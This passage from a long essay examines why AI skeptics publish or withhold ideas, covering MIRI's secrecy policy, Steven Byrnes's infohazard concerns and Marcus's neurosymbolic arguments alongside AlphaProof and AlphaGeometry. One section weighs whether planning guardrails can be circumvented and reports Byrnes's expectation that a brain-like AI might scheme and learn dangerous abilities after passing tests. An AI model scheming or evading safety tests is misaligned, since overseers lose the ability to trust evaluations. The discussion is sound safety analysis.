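That reasoning supports his warnings better than his proposals. Marcus also tells builders to add explicit symbols and a stable record of facts about the world. He could warn the public about invented facts without recommending any remedy. To justify the recommendation, he needs to believe that a more reliable system is also a safer one. That seems right for a medical chatbot but is much less clear for a system that might pursue long plans of its own, since an accurate record of people, places and events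 would help it carry out a harmful plan as well as a useful one. Marcus would count adding these features as safety research, Byrnes would count it as capabilities research, and both would be right.

### What publishing earns them

LeCun says a company will struggle to hire good scientists if it forbids them to discuss their work. Their research may not pay off commercially for twenty years, so they need an earlier way to "score", and conference papers and citations provide it. Publishing also helps managers, who find the long-term value of research hard to judge. If a paper from their own laboratory wins a prize or collects two hundred citations in a few months, they know to take a second look at it.

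These incentives apply fairly strongly to AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded in December 2025. According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Until then, papers and demonstrations are most of what it can show to investors, industrial partners and scientists it wants to hire. The need to show them something would be a sufficient reason to publish, though LeCun hasn't given it as his reason.

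Chollet seems to have put more into his early work on the prize than he earned from it. ARC Prize describes its 2024 team as small and self-funded, with Chollet and Knoop volunteering their time. But the competition left them well placed to start a company, Ndea. They had a famous test on which LLMs had done badly for years. Hundreds of developers from more than 65 countries had also entered Chollet's contests, giving them a useful pool of potential recruits for a laboratory that says it wants the world's most "talent-dense" team in its field. The benchmark is five years older than Ndea, so Chollet can hardly have designed it to promote the company, but he now has a commercial interest in people believing that it measures the right thing.

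Marcus has had commercial interests of his own. Uber bought his company Geometric Intelligence in 2016, and he later co-founded Robust.AI, which makes robots. He reaches people mainly through books, talks and a newsletter, and writers with large audiences have some incentive to complain often and to treat each failure as confirmation of their views. None of this shows that he is insincere, and he was criticising neural networks long before LLMs made the subject popular.

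Scientific credit gives all three the same incentive to publish. Science generally rewards whoever publishes an idea first, and someone who had it earlier but kept quiet gets either no credit or a dispute over who had it first. The prospect of credit would also tempt skeptics who withhold their ideas, so they give up a real benefit by not publishing.

The critics' stated reasons and their incentives mostly favour publishing, so it's hard to tell from their years of publishing which mattered more. The two can conflict when a method is commercially valuable, because someone who wants to profit from it may keep it private rather than let the idea circulate. LeCun and Chollet now run companies that could profit from keeping their methods private.

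### What the companies keep back

AMI Labs has publicly committed to working with the academic community "via open publications and open source". Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes the policy as a "dual-track model" in which the company publishes research, which suggests that it handles some other work, presumably commercial, differently. LeCun told Manyika that publishing is most useful for basic research, and that a company has to stop publishing at some point on the way to a product if it wants to keep its competitive edge.

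For most of AMI's first year, the promise was hard to check because its staff's papers mostly came from work they had done for earlier employers such as Meta, according to French Tech Journal (2026). On 5 October 2026, researchers with clear ties to AMI released a paper on a multi-level planning system, along with its code. Anybody can now run the system and try to improve it, so it counts as a recipe, at least for the maze-solving task on which they reported their main result. This is only one release, but it is consistent with AMI meaning to keep its promise.

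Ndea has promised less. Its manifesto explains the general approach but doesn't mention publishing papers or releasing code. *Ndea*, a profile of the company by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists a team of fifteen and describes a factory for "inventing and commercializing" new ideas. In April 2026 Ndea posted a remark in which Chollet named the method "Symbolic Descent" and called it an alternative to deep learning, but this isn't enough detail for anyone else to reproduce it.

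Chollet asks prize entrants to release their code but has made no matching commitment for his own laboratory, Ndea. This suggests that his objection to trade secrets is weaker when the secret would belong to a small company with a different idea, though it isn't quite hypocrisy, since the entrants are competing for money and know the terms, and Ndea may publish later. The prize hasn't made the field around it open either. ARC Prize knew of at least eight organisations with more than a million dollars in funding that were working on the puzzles in 2024, and four of them were in stealth.

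A cautious skeptic could take only a little comfort from commercial secrecy. It keeps a good method from spreading, but the company that hides the method still uses it, and outsiders who might have found its dangers cannot examine it.

### The beliefs that make publishing reasonable

Publishing a diagnosis of what language models lack makes sense for someone who believes that AGI will do much more good than harm. Chollet believes this, and so does LeCun, who hopes for new medicines, better batteries and answers to the largest questions in science. They would therefore see hastening AGI as a benefit of publishing, not a hazard. Marcus is more guarded. He wants trustworthy AI, and he has asked laboratories to slow down when he thought they were building AI that wasn't.

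Another defence, that AGI is too far off for one publication to matter, is weaker than it seems. All three critics could use it, since they think the most popular route to AGI is a dead end, or at least incomplete. But a paper that brings AGI forward by a month takes away a month of preparation whether AGI was due in five years or in thirty. A long wait helps mainly because somebody else is likely to find the same idea in that time, which reduces the paper's effect. It also helps if the last month of a long preparation is worth less than a month of preparation now. Critics who are trying to bring AGI sooner, however, can't rely on the wait being long. Chollet wants to redirect the field towards AGI, and Ndea hopes for the benefits "in our lifetime".

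The belief that ideas need criticism is different because somebody who fears AGI can also hold it. LeCun holds it most firmly, and Chollet's 2017 tweets suggest that he shares it. It doesn't strictly require publication, since a worried researcher can show an idea to five trusted colleagues. LeCun would say that five colleagues are not enough for a problem this hard, and the dispute over Chollet's essay gives him some support. Two of the sharper responses came from Aaronson and MIRI, and an author looking for private reviewers might not have chosen either. Chollet's later optimism about rapid progress is closer to the view they were defending, but he may have reached it without their influence.

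The remaining claim is that the systems these critics would build are safer than LLMs. Marcus makes it when he says that explicit models of the world would let a chatbot follow its own rules. AMI Labs makes a version of it by promising systems that are "controllable and safe". Chollet makes little use of it, and Ndea's manifesto is about scientific progress and contains no safety argument. For anyone who takes the risk seriously, this is the most important premise, because if it's true, even someone with Byrnes's fears might have a reason to publish.

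### Whether the successor to LLMs would be safer

LeCun bases his argument for safety on how he wants machines to choose their actions. The machine would consider a whole plan before acting, rather than produce an answer word by word as an LLM does. It would use a world model to predict the plan's outcome, compare that outcome with a goal, and search for a better plan. AMI adds that the machine would do this "subject to safety guardrails".

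In symbols, let s be the state of the world, a an action, and f the world model, so that f(s, a) is the predicted next state. The machine looks for the sequence of actions that does the following:

minimise C(final state), subject to R(s) ≤ r for every predicted state s.

C measures how far the result is from the goal. R measures predicted harm, and r is the most harm the designers allow. The machine discards any plan whose predicted harm exceeds r, however well it would achieve the goal.

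A hypothetical warehouse robot shows the appeal. It has to carry a box to a door, which takes 20 seconds by the short route and 35 by the long one. Its world model predicts a 2 percent chance of hitting somebody on the short route and a 0.01 percent chance on the long one. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the robot takes the long route. It doesn't need to be trained on thousands of examples of robots behaving safely, and a customer can't override the limit by talking to it, because the limit is part of the calculation rather than an instruction in the robot's input.

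LLM developers rely much more on training by example. LeCun told Manyika that they can fine-tune a model on common questions, but that there is always a long tail of others on which a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. He was talking about competence, but the same reasoning applies to safety, because a model trained on examples to refuse dangerous requests will sooner or later get a request worded in a way the examples didn't cover. Marcus's nerve-agent example seems to be a case of this.

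But the guardrail works only if the prediction is accurate. If the robot's world model wrongly estimates the chance of a collision on the short route at 0.05 percent, the plan passes the test and the robot takes that route. The world model learned from examples too, and has its own long tail of rare situations. LeCun's design also predicts only an abstract summary of what will happen, deliberately leaving out details that nobody could predict. The summary could omit a small child's next movement, which is hard to predict but matters a great deal, and a guardrail that works from the summary couldn't react to it.

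LeCun thinks a curious machine should know when its predictions are unreliable, and that when it is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to babies who drop toys from a highchair to see whether they fall. But a guardrail that depends on predictions is least trustworthy for those actions. Designers could forbid experiments above some level of uncertainty, or confine them to a simulation, but then the machine would learn less about the parts of the world it understands worst.

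Byrnes objects more generally that nearly everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of capabilities research, the search for something more powerful than LLMs, describes it in language that sounds like safety research. They call it work on controllability, robustness, adaptability or even interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its results. He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. He also expects them to convince colleagues, regulators and campaigners for a pause in AI, who will hear a fellow critic of LLMs and assume they are all on the same side.

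Much of the objection's force comes from the critics' own skepticism. If LLMs can never become AGI, they can never pose the particular dangers of AGI, however badly they behave. A successor that can become AGI might be easier to control on any given task and still leave the world in more danger, because it could do so much more when control failed. Only someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI can argue that LeCun's design would be a safer way to get there, and LeCun doesn't expect that.

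Byrnes also expects a brain-like successor to LLMs to be more prone to scheming and harder to test. It would keep learning, so it might fail at something dangerous during a test and work out how to do it afterwards. He may be wrong, since this is a prediction about machines nobody has built, and he withholds some of the reasoning that leads him to expect them.

The critics' best reply is that somebody will probably build the successor anyway, and that it matters who does it and how openly. If LeCun's group publishes its planners while they are still solving mazes, other people can look for plans that get past the guardrails before anything serious depends on them. They couldn't do that if a company developed the design in private. Byrnes has some reason to welcome this, since he wants researchers to work on the safety of the next kind of AI well before it becomes powerful, and they need designs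 to study. But people can also use the code published for testing the guardrails to build a planner without them.

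## Safety researchers begin to withhold their ideas, 2018 onwards

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" research. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected the release to make AI safer. AI researchers normally posted their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop publishing all its findings.

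MIRI withheld work on alignment, not a diagnosis of LLMs. It was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It wanted a method that was as widely applicable but easier to understand and control. A method that general would also interest people who only wanted more capable AI.

### MIRI's reasons for secrecy

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the danger by comparing two pieces of mathematics. One was interval arithmetic, which uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a room is between 4.0 and 4.1 metres long and between 3.0 and 3.1 metres wide, its area is between 12.0 and 12.71 square metres. The method limits how wrong an answer can be but doesn't make computers faster, so its discoverer could publish it without helping anyone build a more powerful machine. Soares thought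 MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic.

Soares gave probability theory as an example of a theory that contributed to AI indirectly. Knowing it isn't enough to write a program that recognises cats, and a programmer can write one while hardly thinking about probability. But the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, and researchers still use it to understand their networks. A good theory of alignment might likewise lead somebody to a new kind of AI. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether a new insight would have this effect, because the ideas that follow from it may take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should withhold results, possibly for a very long time.

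Soares admitted that this worry matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, a theory from MIRI would hardly have time to change how anyone built it, and would mainly help make those systems safer. Many people at MIRI found this at least plausible, but opinions there differed, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. By the same reasoning, LLM skeptics have more cause for secrecy than most people, because they think AGI's builders still lack a necessary idea.

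Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and he suspected that most of the insights they wanted were among those ideas. MIRI tried setting aside rooms and holding retreats where whatever people said would stay private unless the whole group later agreed to release it. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. But they were judging their own thinking, and a wide-ranging discussion can still produce nothing useful.

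Soares thought much of the time MIRI spent explaining its research to outsiders was wasted. Machine-learning researchers had no use for theories such as logical induction, MIRI's method of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. People who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. Soares preferred to wait until the ideas were clear enough to explain briefly.

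Withholding results because outsiders can't use them is a little at odds with withholding them because somebody might. Soares could reply that early ideas are useless to outsiders while the finished theory may be powerful, and that nobody knows where an early idea will lead. But MIRI had only early ideas, so saving time was probably the better reason for not publishing most of them. MIRI had been cautious even about logical induction, and reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to release it. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said it was paranoid to put so much effort into making sure the theory wasn't dangerous, since it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

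Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to judge possible recruits, for outside scientists to offer criticism, and for donors to see what they were paying for. He also expected that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely somebody else would be to waste effort finding it independently. The fear about donors seems to have been unnecessary. A MIRI employee later dated the first announcement of the policy to April 2017 and said that the organisation had received significantly more money that year than before. The employee also pointed out that cryptocurrency prices had surged in 2017, which may have made some donors richer.

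### What became of MIRI's secret research

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the new research expected it to fail soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he said the part that had most excited him had "largely failed", and that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares wasn't sure why it had failed.

This is rare evidence about the quality of ideas safety researchers have withheld, and it isn't encouraging. The people who knew the work best had overestimated it. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, since few outsiders could tell them what was wrong, but attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail even when the work is public. The project failed as a way to make AI safe, but it might still contain an idea for making AI more powerful, which was MIRI's original worry, and people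 who haven't seen the work can't tell whether it does.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful partly because other researchers would learn what such a policy leads to. They have learned rather little, because nobody knows how MIRI's researchers would have done if they had published.

By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It no longer expected technical work to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It also wanted a wide audience to understand its thinking and regarded candour as a good default. Its views about the technology had changed too. GPT-4 had made some staff more inclined to think that AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms, and in a poll in autumn 2023, most of the researchers who answered expected AGI in less than ten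 years. On Soares's reasoning, both changes weaken the case for secrecy, because builders who already have the ideas they need would gain little from MIRI's.

A MIRI employee discussed the policy more recently in a conversation about *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. A reader had suggested that MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on its more dangerous projects and whether they were still running. The employee confirmed that MIRI had made its research closed by default years earlier because it feared accelerating progress toward superintelligence. But the employee thought the reader was overestimating how much work MIRI had withheld for that reason, and said that this fear wasn't why MIRI published no complete list of its outputs and spending.

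Other safety researchers have made different choices about what to withhold. Conjecture, a London start-up with founders from the open-source group EleutherAI, also made nondisclosure its default, so that it could consider a result's long-term effects before publishing it rather than have to limit the damage afterwards. But it defended EleutherAI's release of language models for anyone to use. Conjecture argued that the dangerous part was the knowledge that LLMs were possible and improved with scale, and that access to a model would help safety researchers more than it would speed up AGI.

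### Why Byrnes wants new algorithms kept private

Unlike MIRI, Steven Byrnes is withholding a diagnosis of LLMs. He briefly gave his reasons in a 2023 footnote. He has since published a much fuller account of how he expects AGI to arrive, which explains why he thinks a single idea about algorithms could matter so much.

He first claims that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. A group of people can build a company from nothing to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. He expects that LLMs will never do the equivalent without human help, whatever tools and training their developers add. Human brains show that some algorithm can do it. In his view, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeated units. The instructions for building it have to fit into roughly 25,000 genes, along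 with those for the rest of the body. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that LLMs lack it, and that nobody has discovered it yet.

The genome's small size limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, but it doesn't show that the brain has something LLMs lack, because the program that trains a transformer is short too. One of his readers thinks the cortex does roughly the same sort of thing as a transformer and that the important difference lies in other parts of the brain. If so, developers might be able to reach AGI by adding something to an LLM rather than replacing it.

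Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI now depends mainly on researchers who test new algorithms on toy models (small systems that solve artificially simple problems) and publish the results. In his view, large laboratories can't turn the wrong algorithm into the right one by buying more computers, but researchers who share papers and code can each contribute part of the right one.

He also expects the right algorithm to need very little computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Byrnes expects the successor to need at most a thousandth of that, or

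2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²².

In 2025 one of Byrnes's readers estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000, which would put this training run at roughly $13,000. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough, though training on one might take many months. Another reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill about three thousand 32-gigabyte graphics cards. Byrnes guesses instead that the brain has no more memory than one good graphics processor, and he is almost certain that it has less than a thousand of them hold.

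Byrnes thinks very little work would remain once the new approach was visibly promising. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of work and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs develop into superintelligence, estimates millions of person-years for a similar stretch. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could soon train such a system, and governments watching a handful of giant data centres would miss most of them.

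*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* asks researchers to keep ideas relevant to transformative AI out of papers, public code and conferences. It also asks managers not to base pay, hiring or promotion on open publication, and points out that companies such as SpaceX publish far less than AI companies do. It makes an exception for disclosures that help safety more than they speed up AI. It says the appeal probably won't delay transformative AI much, "but maybe a bit", and offers no better idea.

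The same beliefs made him doubt that the pause in training giant models, which Marcus and others called for in 2023, would help. A laboratory that can't build a larger model may put more effort into finding a better algorithm, which is the progress he fears most. He acknowledged that a pause could also slow that search, because researchers would have worse programming assistants and companies would have less money to invest, and he wasn't very confident about which effect would be larger.

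The argument for withholding is weaker without the claim about computing power, but it still has some force. If AGI needs both a new algorithm and an enormous data centre, publishing the algorithm would still bring AGI closer, but only a few companies could use it, and governments would know which ones to watch. The argument depends more on the claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. If LLMs can reach AGI with methods laboratories already have, keeping a better algorithm private would delay AGI very little.

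### Leaving builders on the wrong path

Byrnes has another reason for silence, which applies even if his own idea of what should replace LLMs is worthless. Some people want superintelligence as soon as possible and don't worry about the danger. Byrnes thinks that those of them working on LLMs are working on "the wrong thing", and he would rather not persuade them of this because they might start looking for the right thing.

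That makes even a vague diagnosis somewhat risky, because a critic who describes only failures and proposes no remedy could still send talented people to look for one. Chollet complains that LLMs have drawn researchers away from other approaches, but Byrnes considers this one of the better things about LLMs.

Another LessWrong writer argued in 2023 that LLMs were safe because they could never become AGI. Someone replied with a suggestion that went further. Instead of calling for a pause, worried people might encourage companies to commercialise LLMs, which would take over the easier work and leave less profit for a more dangerous kind of AI. The commenter compared this to making the QWERTY keyboard a standard in order to slow everyone's typing. The writer said he pretty much agreed.

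The trouble with this plan is that money spent on LLMs also pays for chips and for training engineers, and a successor to LLMs could use both. It's also unclear what LLM developers would do if they lost faith in the technology. Some would look for a new algorithm, but investors might well invest outside AI. Byrnes's worry seems most justified for individual researchers, who can change direction fairly easily and may already have other ideas.

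He has a different reason for not arguing with people who fear that LLMs will become dangerous. He thinks far too few people work on that danger, and he might be wrong about LLMs, so he doesn't want to draw anyone away from that work. He usually asks such people only to suppose that AGI will come from something else and to consider what would follow.

This restraint works against another of Byrnes's aims, which is to get safety researchers to prepare for brain-like AI long before it looks impressive. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he complains that some who say they have doubts still plan as though they had none. They would be more likely to change their plans if he showed them his reasons. One reader, who thought there was a fair chance that LLMs would fall short, told him that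 the real disagreement was over whether anyone could know this in advance. The reader would gladly study an argument that settled the question but didn't know of one. Byrnes replied that he generally didn't like to discuss it because of information hazards.

### What the withholding skeptics say anyway

Byrnes has written a series introducing the safety of brain-like AI, and many long posts about how the brain learns and what might motivate a machine built on the same principles. In them he says where he thinks the missing algorithm is. He justifies the work by its value for safety, because people can study brains before anyone has built such a machine. The posts could also encourage capabilities researchers to take the brain more seriously, though they would still have to work out what the cortex does, and dozens of published theories conflict on that point.

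He is also open about his predictions. When he withdrew the word "plateau" in June 2026, he noted that it could still fit in one sense, just as chess engines would never get past 50 percent on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, however strong they became at chess. The correction makes his position clearer but harder to test, because he has named only a few of the things he expects LLMs to stay bad at, including running a company without human help.

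Other skeptics in the comments under his 2023 post also stopped partway through their explanations. One said that, like Byrnes, he didn't want to talk about it too much, but he still described the missing approach as "not too different" from what companies were already deploying. He added that nobody would need to understand consciousness or return to old-fashioned symbolic AI to find it, and that he feared various people already knew most of what AGI requires. An AI developer who trusted these remarks could rule out several lines of research.

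Readers can also learn from what a researcher declines to discuss. In the same comments, Byrnes said that researchers had known for decades how important flexible planning is for people but had never got it to work well in AI. When someone asked what he thought of diffusion planning, a recent technique, he called it interesting and said he had no other opinion to share. He may have had none. But if a skeptic criticises bad ideas and says nothing about promising ones, readers can tell which ideas are promising, so a careful skeptic would have to decline to comment on bad ideas as well.

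The LessWrong writer who had called LLMs safe published his doubts about them at length in 2025, although he shares most of Byrnes's fears. He predicted that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He also expected reinforcement learning to transfer poorly to tasks a computer can't easily check, and LLMs to keep losing track of long chains of unfamiliar reasoning. He thought AGI would come from some other discovery, probably in the 2030s, and would by default kill everyone within a year.

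His reasons were mostly failures that other people could see, so he told builders little they didn't already know. He had been more guarded in 2023. He said then that his doubts about turning LLMs into agents rested partly on private thoughts about how such an AGI would work, which he wouldn't share "for obvious reasons".

Publishing in 2025 also let other people disagree with him, whereas nobody can dispute the reasons Byrnes keeps private. Another skeptic replied that LLMs struggle instead when a task depends on many interconnected facts that aren't on the internet, because all of them have to fit into the text the model is working from. Several readers gave their own probabilities for his forecast. One later wrote, without much confidence, that most of it now seemed wrong in direction.

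### Silence that nobody can measure

Nobody knows how many skeptics are withholding ideas, because the only known ones are those who have said they are doing it. A skeptic who never mentions it can't be distinguished from someone who has no doubts or has never thought about the question. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on extinction-level AI risk who thought transformative AI would most likely come from something other than deep neural networks. That might mean that few people share his view, or that others hold it but haven't said so.

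The quality of the hidden ideas is equally uncertain. Byrnes describes his record of forecasting AI as "basically nonexistent", so readers can't use it to judge his private reasons. Some of his critics say his most important claims rest only on his intuition. He might be withholding a better argument, or they might already have seen his best one. MIRI's failed secret project disappointed the people who worked on it, but it was an attempt to build something new, and someone can be right about what LLMs lack without being able to build the replacement.

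Some ideas are never developed enough to be withheld. A researcher whom MIRI funded, and who publishes most of their work, said they don't pursue a line of inquiry if it seems likely to increase risk.

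## Marcus's case for symbolic reasoning, and the later use of tools and proof checkers

Marcus wrote two long papers before ChatGPT's release that contain most of his advice to builders. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He complained, for example, that it needs enormous amounts of data, is easy to fool, and doesn't distinguish causes from correlations. He still wanted to keep it as "one tool among many" and combine it with symbolic AI. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes what the combined system should contain.

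### A rule that works for any number

A symbolic operation applies a rule to a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of a certain kind. For example, the rule y = x + 2 works for every number, so a computer that follows it can turn 3 into 5 and 1,000,000 into 1,000,002 without training on examples.

Marcus contrasts such rules with patterns learned from examples. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy a number from their inputs to their outputs. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, so 15 became 1111 (8 + 4 + 2 + 1). He trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned to copy those and could then copy some even numbers they hadn't been trained on, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, they output 14, or 1110.

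The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the last input unit was never active in the training examples. Because backpropagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, the connections from that input unit never changed. The last output unit learned to stay off, since that was correct in every example. Adding more hidden units or layers didn't help. A program with the instruction "output x" avoids this problem because the instruction doesn't depend on which numbers the program has already processed.

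Marcus thinks people also use rules of this kind. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" recognised the pattern in new syllables.

The networks' answer was still consistent with the even examples, which fit "copy the number" and "copy the number but make the last digit 0" equally well. People prefer the simpler rule, and a designer can build a similar preference into a network by making it treat every digit alike. Marcus accepts that this problem has many fixes, but he objects that they aren't general, so the designer has to find another one when a network fails to extend some other pattern.

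### What Marcus asked builders to add

In his 2020 paper, Marcus calls for a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic operations, and for three things the hybrid would make possible. The first is a large store of general knowledge, such as the fact that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle or drink. The second is a way of reasoning from such facts to the case at hand. The third is a "cognitive model", the updatable record that he elsewhere calls a world model. For example, someone who hears about an empty shelf, then about two books placed on it, then about one more, ends up with a record of a shelf holding three books.

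GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, seemed to keep no such record. Marcus gave it a story about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, and it put the new total at seventeen. When he told it that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it continued "at my mom's house." These mistakes led him to his proposals, though newer models have mostly stopped making mistakes this simple.

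Marcus's example of symbolic reasoning was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent thousands of person-years writing everyday facts in formal logic. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what, and when, in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus acknowledged that most researchers who have heard of Cyc regard it as a failure. He wanted a system that could read a plot summary and build its own model of the story, starting from some built-in understanding of time, space and causality.

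Marcus proposed a design but left out most of the details of how to build it. "Having the right set of primitives is only a start," he wrote, and he compared his advice to telling someone that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language.

Marcus was more definite about what not to do. He argued that transformers, at least in their form at the time, did not produce cognitive models, and he called this "bleak news" for anyone hoping to feed a transformer's output into a reasoning system. He also thought that time spent on bigger word-prediction models might be better spent on cognitive models. Google DeepMind's mathematical systems of 2024 tested both judgements.

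### A network that guesses and a program that checks

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which proves theorems in the formal language Lean. Lean proofs are written as computer code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before.

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that for every whole number n there is a prime number larger than n. Its neural network generates possible next steps based on what remains to be proved. A useful step is to consider p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25, and p is 5. Every number from 2 to n divides n! exactly, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides n! + 1. None of those numbers can be p, so p must be larger than n.

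Lean can confirm this argument, but its rules don't single out n! + 1 from the infinitely many other things one might try. The network can suggest n! + 1, though its suggestions need to be checked. AlphaProof's network therefore suggests possible steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, while a search program tries the steps in Lean and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Bad suggestions waste some computing time but can't get into the finished proof.

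AlphaProof's network was first trained much like an LLM, on about 300 billion word fragments of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. For the main stage of training, a version of Google's Gemini turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, learning from the attempts that Lean accepted. This stage took as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips can do in 20 days.

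*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry almost two years earlier. AlphaGeometry relies more heavily on its symbolic part, an engine that deduces everything it can from the facts about a figure. If that isn't enough, a language model adds a point to the figure and the engine tries again. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into matching halves, and the engine can deduce the rest. The engine also generated the language model's training data, 100 million theorems with proofs, by working out the consequences of nearly a billion random sets of starting facts.

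Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

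The result only partly counts against Marcus's doubts about connecting transformers to reasoning systems, because people translated the olympiad problems into formal language. Marcus had said it was hard to turn ordinary language into a faithful formal model. Gemini's translations were good enough for practice, since AlphaProof can still try to solve a mistranslated problem, but in a contest the translation has to be faithful.

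### How much the symbolic part contributed

In geometry, researchers have measured this by testing different combinations on the same 30 olympiad problems. Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry's engine with and without help. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, built a purely symbolic system around an older technique that turns a figure into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports tests of a symbolic engine with extra points placed at random and with points placed by rules of thumb.

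| Method | Problems solved out of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| The same engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| The same engine, with hand-written rules of thumb | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Symbolic system using Wu's method | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
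| Symbolic engine with random points | 25 | *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving* |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Symbolic engine with newer rules of thumb | 28 | *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving* |

AlphaGeometry's language model added eleven problems to what its engine could solve alone, an apparent success for the hybrid. Random guesses later did as well, which makes the model look much less important. They may have been helped by a better engine in 2025, and 30 problems is a small test. But symbolic methods were evidently stronger in this field than most people had assumed, which supports Marcus's high opinion of symbols more than it supports his case for hybrids.

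The improved AlphaGeometry doesn't settle the matter. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solves 84 percent of the olympiad geometry problems from 25 years, up from 54 percent. They improved the language model, the engine, the search and the training data together. They also extended the formal language in which the system states problems, so that it covered 88 percent of them instead of 66. The older system had solved about 82 percent of the problems it could state. At that rate, if the newly covered problems were no harder, the wider language alone would have raised the score to about 72 percent, so it could account for more than half of the gain.

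Learning mattered far more in AlphaProof. As training continued, it solved more problems with less searching for each. The finished version solved about 30 percent of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, a score that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more steps. Scale and reinforcement learning do explain this result, as some people argue, but the reinforcement learning depended on Lean, which could verify with certainty whether an attempt had succeeded.

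### The claim of vindication

Meanwhile, LLM developers were giving their models ordinary software to use. A model that multiplies 4,817 by 9,263 unaided has to predict the digits of the answer and may easily get one wrong. If it can run code, it can write the multiplication as a line of Python, which applies a rule that works for any two whole numbers and returns 44,619,871.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that two new reasoning models from OpenAI and xAI had proved him right. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbols, and he wrote that the leading developers were moving towards them "quietly and without public acknowledgement". In May 2026 he extended the claim to harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, and called their spread "absolute vindication for what I have been arguing for the last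 30 years" (Marcus 2026).

Marcus had prominent opponents. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, likened symbols to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly believed was necessary to carry light. He also said that European investment in hybrids would be a "huge mistake". According to Scientific American, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, still believes that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His general view is that methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge.

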